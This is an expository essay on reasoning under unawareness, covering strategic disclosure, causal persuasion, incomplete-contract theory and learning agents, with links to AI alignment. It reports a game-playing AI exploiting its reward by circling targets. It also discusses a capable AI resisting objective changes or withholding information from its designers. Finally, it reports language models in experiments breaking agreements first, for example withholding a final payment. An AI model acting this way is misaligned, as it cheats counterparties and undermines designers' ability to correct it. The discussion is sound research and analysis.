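If Alice has thought only of normal drivers, she dares, as she would if she knew about all three types. A rival can make her swerve by telling her about crazy drivers but not bluffers, even though what he says is true and she gives the two types she knows of the right relative weights. Under the full prior, her expected payoff from swerving is about 0.09 lower than if he had told her nothing, and her payoff is 1 lower whenever her opponent is normal or a bluffer.

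The reply to Kokotajlo therefore holds only if Alice ends up aware of everything that matters. It compares her with an agent that knew of the same possibilities from the start, which offers little reassurance if her opponent chose those possibilities. None of the three types has a reason to tell her about bluffers, because all of them do better if she swerves. An open-minded Alice will go back to daring if someone else mentions bluffers, but only if she hasn't yet swerved.

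### What informed parties reveal

Economists have long argued that people can protect themselves against selective disclosure by treating silence as bad news. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, explain the argument with restaurant hygiene ratings, which run from A to F. A restaurant with an A will display it, so customers can infer that a restaurant that displays no rating has a B at best. Restaurants with a B will then display theirs to avoid being taken for worse, and so on down the scale, until only those with an F have nothing to gain from disclosure. Some economists have concluded from such arguments that firms will disclose much financial information without regulation.

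The argument fails if customers have never heard of the ratings, because they then cannot infer anything from an empty window. Even a restaurant with a B, which is better than average, may prefer to hide it if customers would mistake the letter for the result of a pass-or-fail test. Likewise, Alice cannot infer anything from her rival's silence about bluffers if she doesn't know that such a type exists.

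Francetich and Schipper study what an informed party chooses to reveal when the other side is unaware of some possibilities. A buyer wants to hire a contractor but doesn't know his costs. She offers him a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment, and he picks one or rejects them all. Before she writes the menu, he can tell her about a cost level she hasn't thought of. He says only that some contractors have this cost, not that he does.

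Suppose contractors' costs are $0.99, $1.99 or $2.99 a unit. In the table, the buyer's valuation of the work comes from one of Francetich and Schipper's examples, and she considers all the costs she knows of equally likely unless she can infer more from what the contractor tells her.

| Cost the buyer has not thought of | Contractor's own cost | His profit if he says nothing | His profit if he tells her |
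|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3 | 0 | $0.90 |
| $3 | $2 | $0.94 | $90.94 |
| $1 | $1 | $188.96 | $0.98 |

In the first row, the $3 contractor speaks up because he would otherwise have to turn down every contract on the menu. The second row resembles Alice's encounter with a normal predictor. The $2 contractor gains $90 by telling the buyer about $3 contractors, though he isn't one himself. To hire a $3 contractor, she has to add a contract that pays $3 a unit. Cheaper contractors could take that contract too, so she has to pay them more to accept the contracts she designed for them. She loses $90 whenever the contractor is a cheaper one, but she can now also hire a $3 contractor, and by her revised beliefs the change is well worth making.

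Francetich and Schipper prove that if the buyer is unaware only of high costs, every contractor with one of those costs will tell her about all of them. With three levels of cost, the cheaper contractors will tell her too. With more levels, a cheap contractor may prefer to keep quiet, because the buyer might conclude that only expensive contractors would speak up and design her menu for them. In one example with five levels, speaking up would then reduce the cheapest contractor's profit from 278.98 to 277.92.

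If the buyer is unaware only of low costs, she stays unaware of them because no contractor gains by telling her. Contractors with higher costs would look worse by comparison, and the $1 contractor earns more by taking a contract meant for someone with a cost of $2. The buyer pays him $284 for 96 units, though he would have supplied 98 for $98.

Other models also predict partial disclosure. In work that Francetich and Schipper review, an insurer mentions only some of the events that a customer has not thought of, and an expert choosing an action on someone else's behalf reveals only the extreme options.

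### True facts and false conclusions

A careful listener can also draw a false conclusion from true information. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) models a sender who cannot lie about data but chooses which variables to bring to a receiver's attention. The receiver sees exactly how those variables are related in the real world. A naïve receiver accepts any causal story that fits, while a sophisticated one accepts a claim only if it follows from every causal story that fits the variables she knows of.

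Suppose an employee knows that people with MBAs earn more, but is unsure whether the degree raises earnings or high earnings lead people to get the degree. In this example, neither is true. Ability and social skills make people more likely both to get an MBA and to earn well. A business school could mislead even a sophisticated employee by drawing her attention to work experience, which also raises earnings.

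Experience and having an MBA are unrelated in the population as a whole, but they are related among people with high earnings. Someone who earns a lot with little experience probably has unusual ability, and able people are more likely to have MBAs. The employee has not thought of ability or social skills. With only three variables, the only explanation available to her is that experience and the MBA each raise earnings, and this conclusion is false.

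Her employer would find it much harder to correct the mistake. If he tells her about ability, she will still see a correlation between MBAs and earnings among people of equal ability, because social skills affect both, and she will go on believing that the degree helps. He has to tell her about every common cause, and there could be many. Burkovskaya and Starkov do find one limit on deception. If y causes x, no selection of variables can convince a sophisticated receiver that x causes y.

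The order in which people speak also matters. Suppose the employer could instead point to a scholarship lottery that affects who gets an MBA but not what they earn. If he speaks first, the same kind of reasoning leads the employee to believe that high earnings cause people to get MBAs. That belief is also false, but it protects her against the school's campaign. If the school speaks first, mentioning the lottery no longer works on its own, because no causal explanation using only the variables she knows of fits all the data. The employer then has to reveal both ability and social skills.

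This advantage of speaking first resembles the commitment race, except that the parties compete to shape what someone else can conceive of. An open-minded agent is less vulnerable to the first speaker than Burkovskaya and Starkov's receiver, who keeps her first story until new data refute it. Alice sets her prior from scratch each time her list of possibilities grows, so the order in which she hears about crazy drivers and bluffers doesn't matter, provided she hears about both before she acts.

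### Whether suspicion helps

Alice might protect herself by asking why her rival told her about crazy drivers. Just hearing about them shows her that her list was incomplete, which is a reason to think it still is. In Halpern and Piermont's model, an agent can use placeholders for possibilities she cannot name. When she becomes aware of something new, she rules out the cases in which nothing was missing.

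Suppose Alice first assigned probability 0.9 to her list being complete, 0.06 to its lacking one type, and 0.04 to its lacking two. Once she hears about crazy drivers, the chance that another type is missing is 0.04/0.10 = 0.4. She can also guess that this type would favor not swerving, because her rival wants her to swerve and would probably have mentioned any other type that gave her a reason to.

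Even this may not be enough. Suppose she assumes that if a type is missing, it is a driver who backs down, and she is certain to be facing him. The crazy type then has a prior of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is still above 1/10, so she swerves. To dare again, she would have to give more than half of her prior to a type that nobody has described to her. In the example this would be correct, because bluffers have 6/11 of the full prior, but she cannot know that. If she instead ignored everything her rivals told her, she would keep crashing into crazy drivers, as in the unexploitable version.

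Suspicion can also stop people from telling an agent useful things. The buyer in Francetich and Schipper's model knows that only a contractor with $1 costs could gain by telling her that such costs are possible. If one did, she would infer his cost and offer him a contract that left him 98 cents, so he keeps quiet. If she were less suspicious, and gave such costs a probability of only 0.1 after hearing about them, he would earn two cents more by speaking than by staying silent.

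Burkovskaya and Starkov assume that the employee doesn't suspect there are variables she hasn't thought of. If she did, she could explain any data by a hidden common cause, such as God's will, and would have no obvious way to choose between explanations. She could assume hidden causes only when nothing else fits. Under that rule, she would discover that something was missing if she heard about both work experience and the scholarship lottery. If she heard only about work experience, the school's story would fit without a hidden cause, and the rule would give her no reason to doubt it.

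Suspicion therefore protects an agent best when she has several informants whose interests conflict. Burkovskaya and Starkov note that a receiver will eventually reach the truth if, for each of her remaining false beliefs, someone has an incentive to reveal what refutes it. Alice cannot count on this in the car, where every type of opponent wants her to swerve. She would do better to ask someone with no stake in the game before she sets out, or to give an informed party an incentive to tell her everything, as some contracts are designed to do.

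## What incomplete contracts show about commitments and surprises

People who sign a contract commit to a plan much as an updateless agent commits to a policy, and neither can think of everything. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't say what should happen in every situation that matters to the parties. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives three usual reasons for this. A court may be unable to check whether an event has occurred, the parties may not have foreseen it or been able to describe it, or writing it down may cost too much. Only the second reason involves unawareness, and economists have argued for decades about how much it matters.

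### Hold-up

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant that burns coal from the mine next door. Their contract fixes the price and quantity of coal for many years but does not mention ash. Ten years later, ash starts to matter, because high-ash coal is cheaper to mine and more expensive to burn. The mine can supply this coal without breaking the contract. The plant has no good alternative because it chose its site to be near this mine, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, a problem economists call hold-up.

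The plant may well expect something of the kind, even if it can't say what the dispute will be about. Suppose it can spend e million dollars on a boiler designed for this mine's coal. The boiler saves 8√e million if the coal is clean and nothing if it isn't. Suppose also that some gap in the contract is sure to let the mine withhold clean coal, that clean coal costs the mine nothing extra, and that the two sides then renegotiate and split the saving equally. All figures are in millions of dollars:

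| Cost of the boiler | Saving | Plant's half, less the cost | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 24 | 3 | 15 |
| 16 | 32 | 0 | 16 |

The two sides together would gain most from a boiler costing 16 million, but the plant does best by spending 4 million. The renegotiation succeeds in getting the plant its clean coal. The two sides together still lose 4 million because the plant had earlier protected itself by investing less.

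The plant could avoid the problem by buying the mine. In the theory that Hart developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore, the owner of an asset is whoever decides how to use it in cases the contract doesn't cover. As owner, the plant could order clean coal, keep the whole saving and spend 16 million. But the mine's manager would then need permission to try her own ideas for cutting costs, and the plant could demand a share of the savings, so she would have less reason to look for such ideas. The parties can settle in advance who will decide in cases they haven't foreseen, though whoever gives up the decision loses something. An open-minded agent makes a similar arrangement with its later, more aware self.

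### Contracts written in payoffs

Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that failing to foresee events need not matter. To decide how much to spend on a boiler, the plant has to estimate what the boiler might be worth. If it can do that, the contract can refer to those values and leave the physical details for later. Suppose a buyer will need a good that nobody can yet describe but that will be worth v to her. The contract can require the seller to describe a good eventually, and require the buyer either to take it and pay v or to reject it and pay nothing. The seller then has a strong incentive to offer the right good. An advance payment can divide the gain between them however they like.

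Such a contract is harder to write when the parties will know the relevant values but a court won't. Suppose the mine's manager keeps half of whatever she saves by cutting costs. Her payment then depends on her cost, and she has a motive to overstate it. Hart explains how a mechanism of the kind Maskin and Tirole propose would stop her. Say her true cost is $6 million and she reports $10 million.

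1. The plant can accept her figure or challenge it with a lower one, here 6 million.
2. If the plant challenges her, she pays a large fine to a third party, say 100 million.
3. She then chooses whether to supply the coal at a price halfway between the two figures, which is 8 million. With a true cost of 6 million she gains 2 million by supplying it. If she does, she has shown that she lied, and the third party gives the fine to the plant. With a true cost of 10 million she would lose 2 million, so she would refuse, and the plant would have to pay 100 million to the third party.

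The plant therefore challenges her only when she lies, so she tells the truth and nobody pays a fine. Maskin and Tirole proved that in most models economists were using, such mechanisms do as well as a contract that describes every event in advance. The parties must only be able to assign probabilities to their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate.

There are exceptions. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a producer who works hard makes blue widgets and one who shirks makes red ones, though nobody cares about the colour. A contract that paid only for blue widgets would reward effort perfectly. If the parties don't foresee the colours, they have to pay for quality instead, which depends partly on luck.

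The main reply is that the two sides can renegotiate. Suppose the plant has challenged the manager's lie, and she must now choose whether to supply the coal. If she refuses, the plant will owe 100 million to an outsider, so both sides would rather cancel the contract and have the plant pay her 50 million. That is far more than the 2 million she would gain by supplying, so she refuses, and the plant's justified challenge fails. The plant can foresee this and won't challenge her, so she can safely overstate her cost. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, which Hart and Moore wrote in response to Maskin and Tirole, presents a model in which renegotiation does even more damage. Maskin notes that in this model a mechanism achieves no more than having no contract.

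Maskin and Tirole think that determined parties could prevent renegotiation. They could register their contract publicly and add a clause that lets either of them collect a large penalty by producing evidence of a second deal. If they can't prevent renegotiation, they may be able to replace the fine with a gamble, in which the two parties toss a coin for a huge sum when a challenge fails. The gamble is worth nothing on average, so the manager has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. But if the plant's owners are averse to risk, the gamble is enough to deter them from making a false challenge.

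The reply therefore works only if the parties don't mind risk and cannot use outsiders. Hart later said he was uncomfortable with these assumptions. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published the idea, he knew of no real contract that used such a mechanism, and he concluded that people who write contracts are not fully rational.

Both sides in this dispute assume that the parties know what they might gain or lose, an assumption that fails when people are truly unaware. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, point out that Maskin and Tirole's parties are aware of every possible payoff and are only unable to describe in advance how it might come about. Suppose it has never occurred to the plant that the contract might have a gap. It expects to keep the whole saving, so it spends 16 million on the boiler. When the mine holds it up, the plant gets half of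 the 32 million saving, which only covers the boiler, and the mine gains the other 16 million. The plant now invests the efficient amount, but only because it didn't foresee the hold-up.

Alice makes the same kind of mistake in Chicken. She is certain at the start that a policy of daring will give her a payoff of 0, so a contract written in terms of payoffs would have no clause for a crash. Maskin conceded in 2002 that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs.

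### Contracts with an unaware party

More recent models drop this assumption. *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2012) studies an insurer who has thought of every relevant risk and a customer who hasn't. The customer becomes aware of any event the policy mentions. Filiz-Ozbay shows that the insurer may deliberately leave events out.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a flood will do $100,000 of damage, so flood cover costs the insurer $1,000 on average. If a customer who read about floods would pay $1,300 for the cover, the insurer profits by mentioning them. But reading about floods does not tell her how likely they are. If she would assume they are very rare and pay only $300, the insurer does better to say nothing, and she may not discover the gap in her cover until her house floods. Competition helps, because a rival insurer may gain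 by telling her.

In *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, Herweg and Schmidt (2020) consider a buyer whose design may contain flaws. Two sellers may each have noticed some of them. If the buyer gives the job to the lowest bidder, a seller who has spotted a flaw has a reason to keep quiet, because he can win the contract and then charge for the correction when the buyer can no longer easily go elsewhere. Herweg and Schmidt propose that the buyer first offer the sellers a reward for reporting flaws, and then have them compete to build the corrected design.

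Their model assumes that repairing a flaw costs the same whoever does it, and that an industry expert can verify this cost. They first work out the best scheme for a buyer who knows what flaws are possible, then argue that a second scheme gives the same results without that knowledge. Pram and Schipper object that this argument leaves out how the sellers' expectations, and so their behaviour, might change as they become aware of more.

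### Getting an expert to speak

In both of these models the informed party can profit from silence. Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, asks how someone can induce an expert to tell him everything. An investor must choose among three assets with the help of a broker, who earns more commission on some than on others. The exchange rate is equally likely to be good or bad, and the payoffs are:

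| | Asset A | Asset B | Asset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor, good exchange rate | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Investor, bad exchange rate | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Broker, either exchange rate | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The investor has never thought about exchange rates, so he can only choose one asset for all cases. He knows what each is worth to him on average and chooses B, which gives him 3 and the broker 2. If she told him about exchange rates, he would want A when the rate is good and B when it is bad. That would give him 5 and her only 1, so she doesn't tell him.

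In Piermont's solution, the investor commits to B unless the broker agrees to a replacement. If she then tells him about exchange rates, he has to offer her at least 2. His best offer is C when the rate is good and B when it is bad, which gives him 4 and her 3. (Piermont's text names a different contract, but with these payoffs that contract would leave the investor worse off than B.) Both gain, and the investor made his commitment without knowing what he would hear.

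The broker may still reveal things slowly. Suppose the investor has not heard of asset B either, so he starts with A, which gives him 2 and her nothing. If she told him everything at once, he could choose A and B for himself and get 5, because her payoff of 1 would still be better than nothing. She does better to mention B first and wait until he has committed to it before telling him about exchange rates. They then end up with 4 and 3, as before.

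Piermont proves that this procedure can achieve any outcome that an expert's voluntary disclosure can produce. To get the best guarantee, an investor should choose the best contract the broker will accept in each round, as if the broker had nothing more to tell him. He therefore doesn't need a probability for what he has missed, the requirement that made catch-alls so hard to use.

However, the model assumes that a new idea never changes the value of a contract the investor could already describe. He knew from the start that B was worth 3 on average, whereas Alice did not know the average value of daring, which falls from 0 to −10p when she thinks of a crazy predictor. Piermont's procedure therefore doesn't cover the discoveries that make an agent want to revise its prior.

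Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, deal with several people who are each aware of different things. In their example, two sellers bid for a project with three cost items. Seller 1 has overlooked item c, and seller 2 has overlooked item a:

| Item | Seller 1, first bid | Seller 2, first bid | Seller 1, revised | Seller 2, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 23 | | 23 | 19 |
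| b | 41 | 38 | 41 | 38 |
| c | | 29 | 16 | 29 |
| Total | 64 | 67 | 80 | 86 |

A mediator combines the two lists and sends the full list back. Each seller then fills in the missing cost but cannot change the figures already given, and the process stops when nobody has anything to add. Seller 1 is cheaper both in the first bids and after the missing costs are added. But if seller 1's cost for item c had been 25 instead of 16, its true total would have been 89, and choosing by the first bids would have given the job to the wrong seller.

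To make honesty worthwhile, Pram and Schipper adapt a well-known payment scheme in which each participant's payment reflects how their report affects everyone else. They add a reward for raising awareness. If one participant alone is the first to report everything on the final list, they receive the reward, and the others split its cost equally. The reward is large enough to cover the most they could lose by speaking up. In the example, neither seller gets a reward, because each missed an item.

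With these payments, honest reporting is best for each participant at every stage, whatever the others do, and the process takes at most three rounds. The scheme works partly because people can hide what they are aware of but can't describe something they have never thought of. One version never needs outside money, so Pram and Schipper conclude that unforeseen events don't justify running a deficit.

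A drawback is that people who suspect they have overlooked something may refuse to take part, because they fear having to pay for other people's discoveries.

The buyer in this scheme can promise to choose whatever is efficient given everything the participants end up aware of, though she can't promise a particular outcome for costs she has never heard of. An open-minded agent also commits to a standard instead of a particular outcome. But a court could later check the buyer's choice against the reported costs, and nobody has a comparable record of the prior an agent should have had.

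### What the law does about surprises

Most contracts contain no such mechanism, and when something unexpected happens the parties may end up in court. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a man had hired a London music hall for a series of concerts, and it burned down before the first one. The contract did not mention fire. The judges excused both sides, reasoning that the agreement depended on the hall's continued existence.

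American law goes further and can excuse a seller whose performance has become impracticable, even if it is still possible. The contract must have been made on the basic assumption that the event responsible would not happen. Courts apply such excuses sparingly, and higher costs alone are rarely enough. After the Suez Canal closed in 1956, the House of Lords held that a company that had sold Sudanese groundnuts to a buyer in Hamburg still had to ship them, even if that meant going round the Cape of Good Hope.

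The legal test is somewhat like open-mindedness, because a judge looks at what the parties assumed when they signed and doesn't excuse a seller for now wanting to get out of the deal. But excuses also weaken the incentive to take precautions. Suppose the owner of a hall could spend $1,000 to reduce the chance of a fire from 3 to 1 per cent, and a fire would cost the person hiring it $100,000. If the owner is liable for that loss, the precautions reduce the owner's expected liability by $2,000. If the court would excuse the owner, the only benefit to the owner is a lower risk of losing the hall itself.

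Courts also fill gaps without cancelling the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Nobody means this promise to require payment for rotten peas, although its wording looks complete. American law imposes a duty of good faith in every contract. If the mine chose high-ash coal only to extract money from the plant, a judge might find that it had violated this duty without breaking any written term.

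The parties can instead agree in advance how they will revise their contract. They might tie the price to an index, or promise to negotiate after a major change and accept an arbitrator's decision if they cannot agree. Such clauses can also have gaps. In 1967 the aluminium producer Alcoa agreed to process metal for a company called Essex at a price partly linked to an index of industrial prices. In the 1970s the cost of electricity rose much faster than the index, and Alcoa stood to lose more than $75 million. A federal judge rewrote the price formula in 1980, but few other courts have followed that example.

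*Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore 2004) treats a contract as a list of outcomes. The parties commit never to consider outcomes that aren't on the list, and later bargain freely over those that are. A longer list leaves more room to adapt but gives less protection to a party who has invested. Similarly, an updateless agent could permanently exclude a few policies, such as giving in to a certain kind of threat, and stay open-minded about the rest.

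*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) examines a further weakness of revision procedures between two parties. The parties can't rely on any procedure that they would both later prefer to abandon, because they can agree to scrap the original contract and write a new one.

### An AI's objective as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply these ideas to artificial intelligence. Designers often train an AI system with a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. Like a contract, the formula reflects the situations its designers thought of. When OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle a group of targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them as people who write contracts do.

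Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not mention vases. A human worker whose contract also does not mention vases would walk round it. She knows that her employer, her colleagues and perhaps a court would blame her for breaking it, so her contract includes an implied term about vases.

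Adding a general rule against disturbing things would not be enough. If the boxes held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed, nobody would mind the broken vase, unless perhaps it was sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what the community around them would condemn, and to count likely condemnation against an action.

They also expect a form of hold-up, in which a capable system already pursuing one objective may have reason to resist a better one, or to withhold information that would lead its designers to change it. The designers might then have to make the change worthwhile for the system. An AI that is uncertain about its objective may be more willing to accept correction, because it can treat human input as information about what the objective should be.

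*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to large language models. A complete contract for such a model would need a correct reward for every possible response to every possible input, and there are too many of these pairs to list. According to the paper, the implications for language models were still underexplored seven years after the original proposal.

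The comparison explains well why objectives have gaps, but it gives less guidance on how an agent should fill them alone. The worker who walks round the vase relies on other people's judgement of what her contract implies. If she and her employer disagree, a court can decide, and normally neither can change the terms without the other's consent. An agent revising its own commitment has no court and no second party. When Alice is in the car and thinks of crazy predictors, she alone decides what her original policy left out, what prior she should have had and whether she may now swerve. She also has a stake in the decision, because she will crash if she doesn't swerve.

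She has no partner to split a gain with, so the kind of hold-up that troubles the plant cannot arise between her earlier and later selves. It can arise if other people rely on her. A plant that builds next to an open-minded mine has to worry about both the mine's greed and its new ideas, and either worry may lead it to invest too little. The mine could reassure the plant by promising to revise its policy only with the plant's consent, as Piermont's investor does with the broker.

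This doesn't help in the counterfactual mugging. If the agent thinks of No-mega after the coin has landed tails and stops paying, the loss falls on the agent it would have been had the coin landed heads, and nobody can ask that agent for consent.

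## Learning systems that meet possibilities outside their models

A computer program can record all its beliefs at every moment. Researchers can then see how those beliefs changed when the program encountered something new, and can rerun it under different conditions, but the record won't contain the prior the program should have had. Since 2010, researchers have designed agents that discover new actions and variables. More recently, they have observed language models making agreements with each other and keeping or breaking them.

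### Searching for unknown actions

The early work uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. Learning algorithms for these problems normally assume that the agent knows which actions it can take and only has to find out what they do. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops that assumption. Its agent starts with some of the actions, plus one called "explore" that may reveal another. The agent is aware that it may be missing some actions, but it can't take them until it discovers them.

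The agent acts near-optimally if it earns almost as much as an agent that knew every action from the start. Whether it can learn to do so depends on D(1, t), the probability that its t-th search succeeds when one action remains to be found and all earlier searches have failed. The condition is that these probabilities have an infinite sum:

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞.

If the sum is finite and no single search is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal results. Suppose D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1)². The chance that the first t searches all fail is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is 0.75 after one search and 0.55 after nine. It stays above ½ however long the agent searches, even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what that action is worth. If D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1) instead, the sum is infinite, and the chance that the first t searches all fail is 1/(t +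 1), which falls to 1 in 100 after 99 searches.

Halpern and colleagues also give an algorithm, URMAX, that succeeds whenever the condition holds. It searches each state until it is unlikely to have missed anything. With 10 states, a 1 in 100 chance of success per search and a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent, that takes 669 searches in each state. The agent has to supply D(1, t) itself, and the right value depends on what it is looking for. When someone is looking for the power button on a new phone, each spot she rules out raises the chance that the next try will succeed, but repeated failure to find a proof may reasonably lower her estimate of that chance.

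Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, applied the idea to a humanoid robot that had to teach itself to walk. Ten basic movements and up to eight time steps allow 111,111,110 sequences, nearly all of which would make the robot fall. The robot counts as aware of a sequence once someone has programmed it in or the robot has simulated it. It found several ways of walking, forwards and backwards, some of them nothing like a human's. But it could have listed every sequence in advance, and just didn't know which ones were useful. In this respect, it is more like an agent that has a universal prior but hasn't yet run most of the programs than like a tenant who has never thought of a sale.

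### New variables from an expert

Some ideas are hard to find by searching. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a barley farmer whose crop comes out deformed although she chose her usual seed and fertiliser. A neighbour tells her about a fungus that spreads in hot weather, and about fungicide. She would probably never have thought of either by planting more barley. She also can't go back and check which of her earlier harvests had the fungus.

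*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extended this work to tasks with many steps. In one task, a robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, and it gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. At first it is aware of only one action, moving, and one variable, whether its owner has coffee. When the robot does badly, an expert names a better action. If the expert advises fetching the umbrella on Monday and setting off without it on Tuesday, and the two days look identical to the robot, it can infer that it is missing a variable. It then asks what was different and learns about rain.

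The robot then has to fit the new variable into its beliefs. Suppose it already knows about rain, and gives 0.8 to the hypothesis that getting wet depends on rain and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it depends on nothing the robot is aware of. It now discovers umbrellas. Innes and Lascarides set aside a fixed share, 0.1 in their experiments, for hypotheses that involve the newcomer:

| Getting wet depends on | Before | After |
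|---|---|---|
| rain only | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| neither | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| rain and umbrella | | 0.08 |
| umbrella only | | 0.02 |

The old hypotheses stay in the ratio 4 to 1, as reverse Bayesianism requires. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the new hypothesis's probability, so the designers chose it. That works for a robot that will collect plenty of data, but it wouldn't help Alice. If she gave every new type of driver a probability of 0.1, she would be exactly at her threshold and have no reason to prefer either policy.

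The coffee robot learned the best policy, and did so faster than a version that wiped its beliefs after each discovery. The same was true in a factory task with 774,144 combinations of state and action. When the expert was more tolerant of mistakes, the robot usually never heard that it could fetch an umbrella, because it was already doing well enough. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's losses eventually fall within the expert's tolerance, provided that every variable matters to the best policy. They also assume that the expert knows everything, never errs and wants to help, whereas Alice's opponents know a good deal but all want her to swerve.

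The method also suits an updateless agent less well than an updateful one. The 0.8 and 0.2 are the robot's beliefs after all its experience so far, not its original prior, and the method discards the data behind them. An updateful learner loses little by this, but an open-minded updateless agent needs the prior it should have had at time 0, and it couldn't work that out from the 0.8 and 0.2 unless it had kept its data.

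### Surprises about cause and effect

In this earlier work the agent's list of variables is incomplete, but nothing on it is wrong. The 2026 model in *Unintended Consequences* also covers agents that are sure of something false. The agent assigns probabilities to causal models, which are sets of equations for how some variables determine others. For any set of causal models, she also has reserve beliefs, the probabilities she would adopt on learning that the true model is in that set, even if she now gives the set probability zero. When something happens that none of her current models can explain, she switches to her reserve beliefs about the models that can. Ordinary conditioning would fail here because it would require dividing by zero.

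The main example is a story about a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. The snake population can be 0, 1 or 2. Each point lowers his payoff by 2, and offering the bounty lowers it by 1. Without a bounty, the population is 1 and his payoff is −2. He expects the bounty to reduce the population to 0, for a payoff of −1. But people start breeding cobras to collect the money, so the population rises to 2 and his payoff is −5. He can't explain the increase with his old model, so he adopts one that includes breeding and cancels the bounty.

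Other agents never find out that their models are wrong. If a tribe believes the sun rises only because of its ritual, and performs the ritual before every sunrise, each morning seems to confirm the belief. Some agents keep switching between wrong models. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time, but the agent considers only two models: in one, the first action succeeds three quarters of the time and the second half the time, and in the other the figures are reversed. If she keeps taking the first action, it succeeds half the time, as the second model predicts, so she switches to the second action. That also succeeds half the time, as the first model predicts, so she switches back. She alternates forever because she never sees anything surprising enough to make her look for a third model.

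The reserve beliefs are an outsider's description of how the agent will react, and the agent need not have them in mind. The model therefore describes what the governor believes once he has thought of breeding, but not how he comes to think of it.

A second version is about an agent who suspects that her models are incomplete. She gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of leading to something she can't foresee, and puts a single value, v*, on such a surprise. An action is then worth

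ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (its expected value by the models she has).

The agent explores when her familiar options are worth little. Suppose she values a surprise at v* = 20. If a familiar action has a 0.01 chance of a surprise and is otherwise worth 10, its expected value is 0.2 + 9.9 = 10.1. If a strange action has a 0.2 chance of a surprise and is otherwise worth 6, its expected value is 4 + 4.8 = 8.8, so she chooses the familiar one. If the familiar action were otherwise worth only 7, its expected value would be 7.13, and she would try the strange one.

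The formula is much less useful for deciding whether to keep a commitment, because v* is the same whichever action leads to the surprise. In the counterfactual mugging, if a surprise is equally likely whether the agent pays or refuses, v* cancels out and the agent pays, as it did when it had no idea which action its catch-all favored.

### What awareness would mean in a language model

All these agents have an explicit list of actions, variables or causal models, and their awareness grows when the list does. A language model has no such list and comes up with hypotheses as it writes, and the prompt affects which ones. So it is unclear what its prior and its awareness state would be.

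The prior could be the probability the model gives to each possible piece of text. In the usual design no text has probability zero, so a language model nominally allows for No-mega, much as a universal prior does. But the probability of writing a sentence isn't the probability that the sentence is true. A model writing a children's story may be quite likely to say that the moon is made of cheese. The prior could instead be the figure the model gives when asked how many drivers would never swerve. A policy needs this kind of number, but the person asking has already supplied the idea, and a different wording may get a different figure.

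Steele and Stefánsson's test for awareness is a reasonable place to start. It asks whether the agent can factor a possibility into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. By this test, a language model would be aware of whatever it takes into account in a given context without anyone mentioning it. Its awareness would then be a matter of degree, since it might consider crazy drivers in 30 runs out of 100. Its awareness could also shrink when an idea drops out of its context window.

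These are conjectures about how to apply the terms, and the experiments below don't establish that a language model has a stable prior of either kind. But unlike Alice, a model can have the dare deleted from its context, and an operator can then ask the same model how common crazy predictors are. The dare can influence that answer only through the choice of question. This doesn't show that the answer is the prior the model *should* have had.

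### Agreements between language models

Three experiments published in 2026 had language models make agreements and then carry them out. In the one closest to a real contract, from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), one model ordered meals from another for 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. In most versions, ingredient prices varied at random, some food spoiled and some orders arrived short. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, and their only instruction was to get as much as they could for themselves.

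The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of the contracts had a clause for what to do if something went wrong. The models did well when nothing was random, but in one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that left both sides better off on average.

Sajja and colleagues tested performance separately, on 180 ready-made contracts. The other party was often a program that kept its side for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of these games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6-Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment once it had all its food. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty wasn't the reason. When the prompt included an instruction not to break the contract first, or a description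 of future dealings with the same partner, the rate dropped to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the models also earned less.

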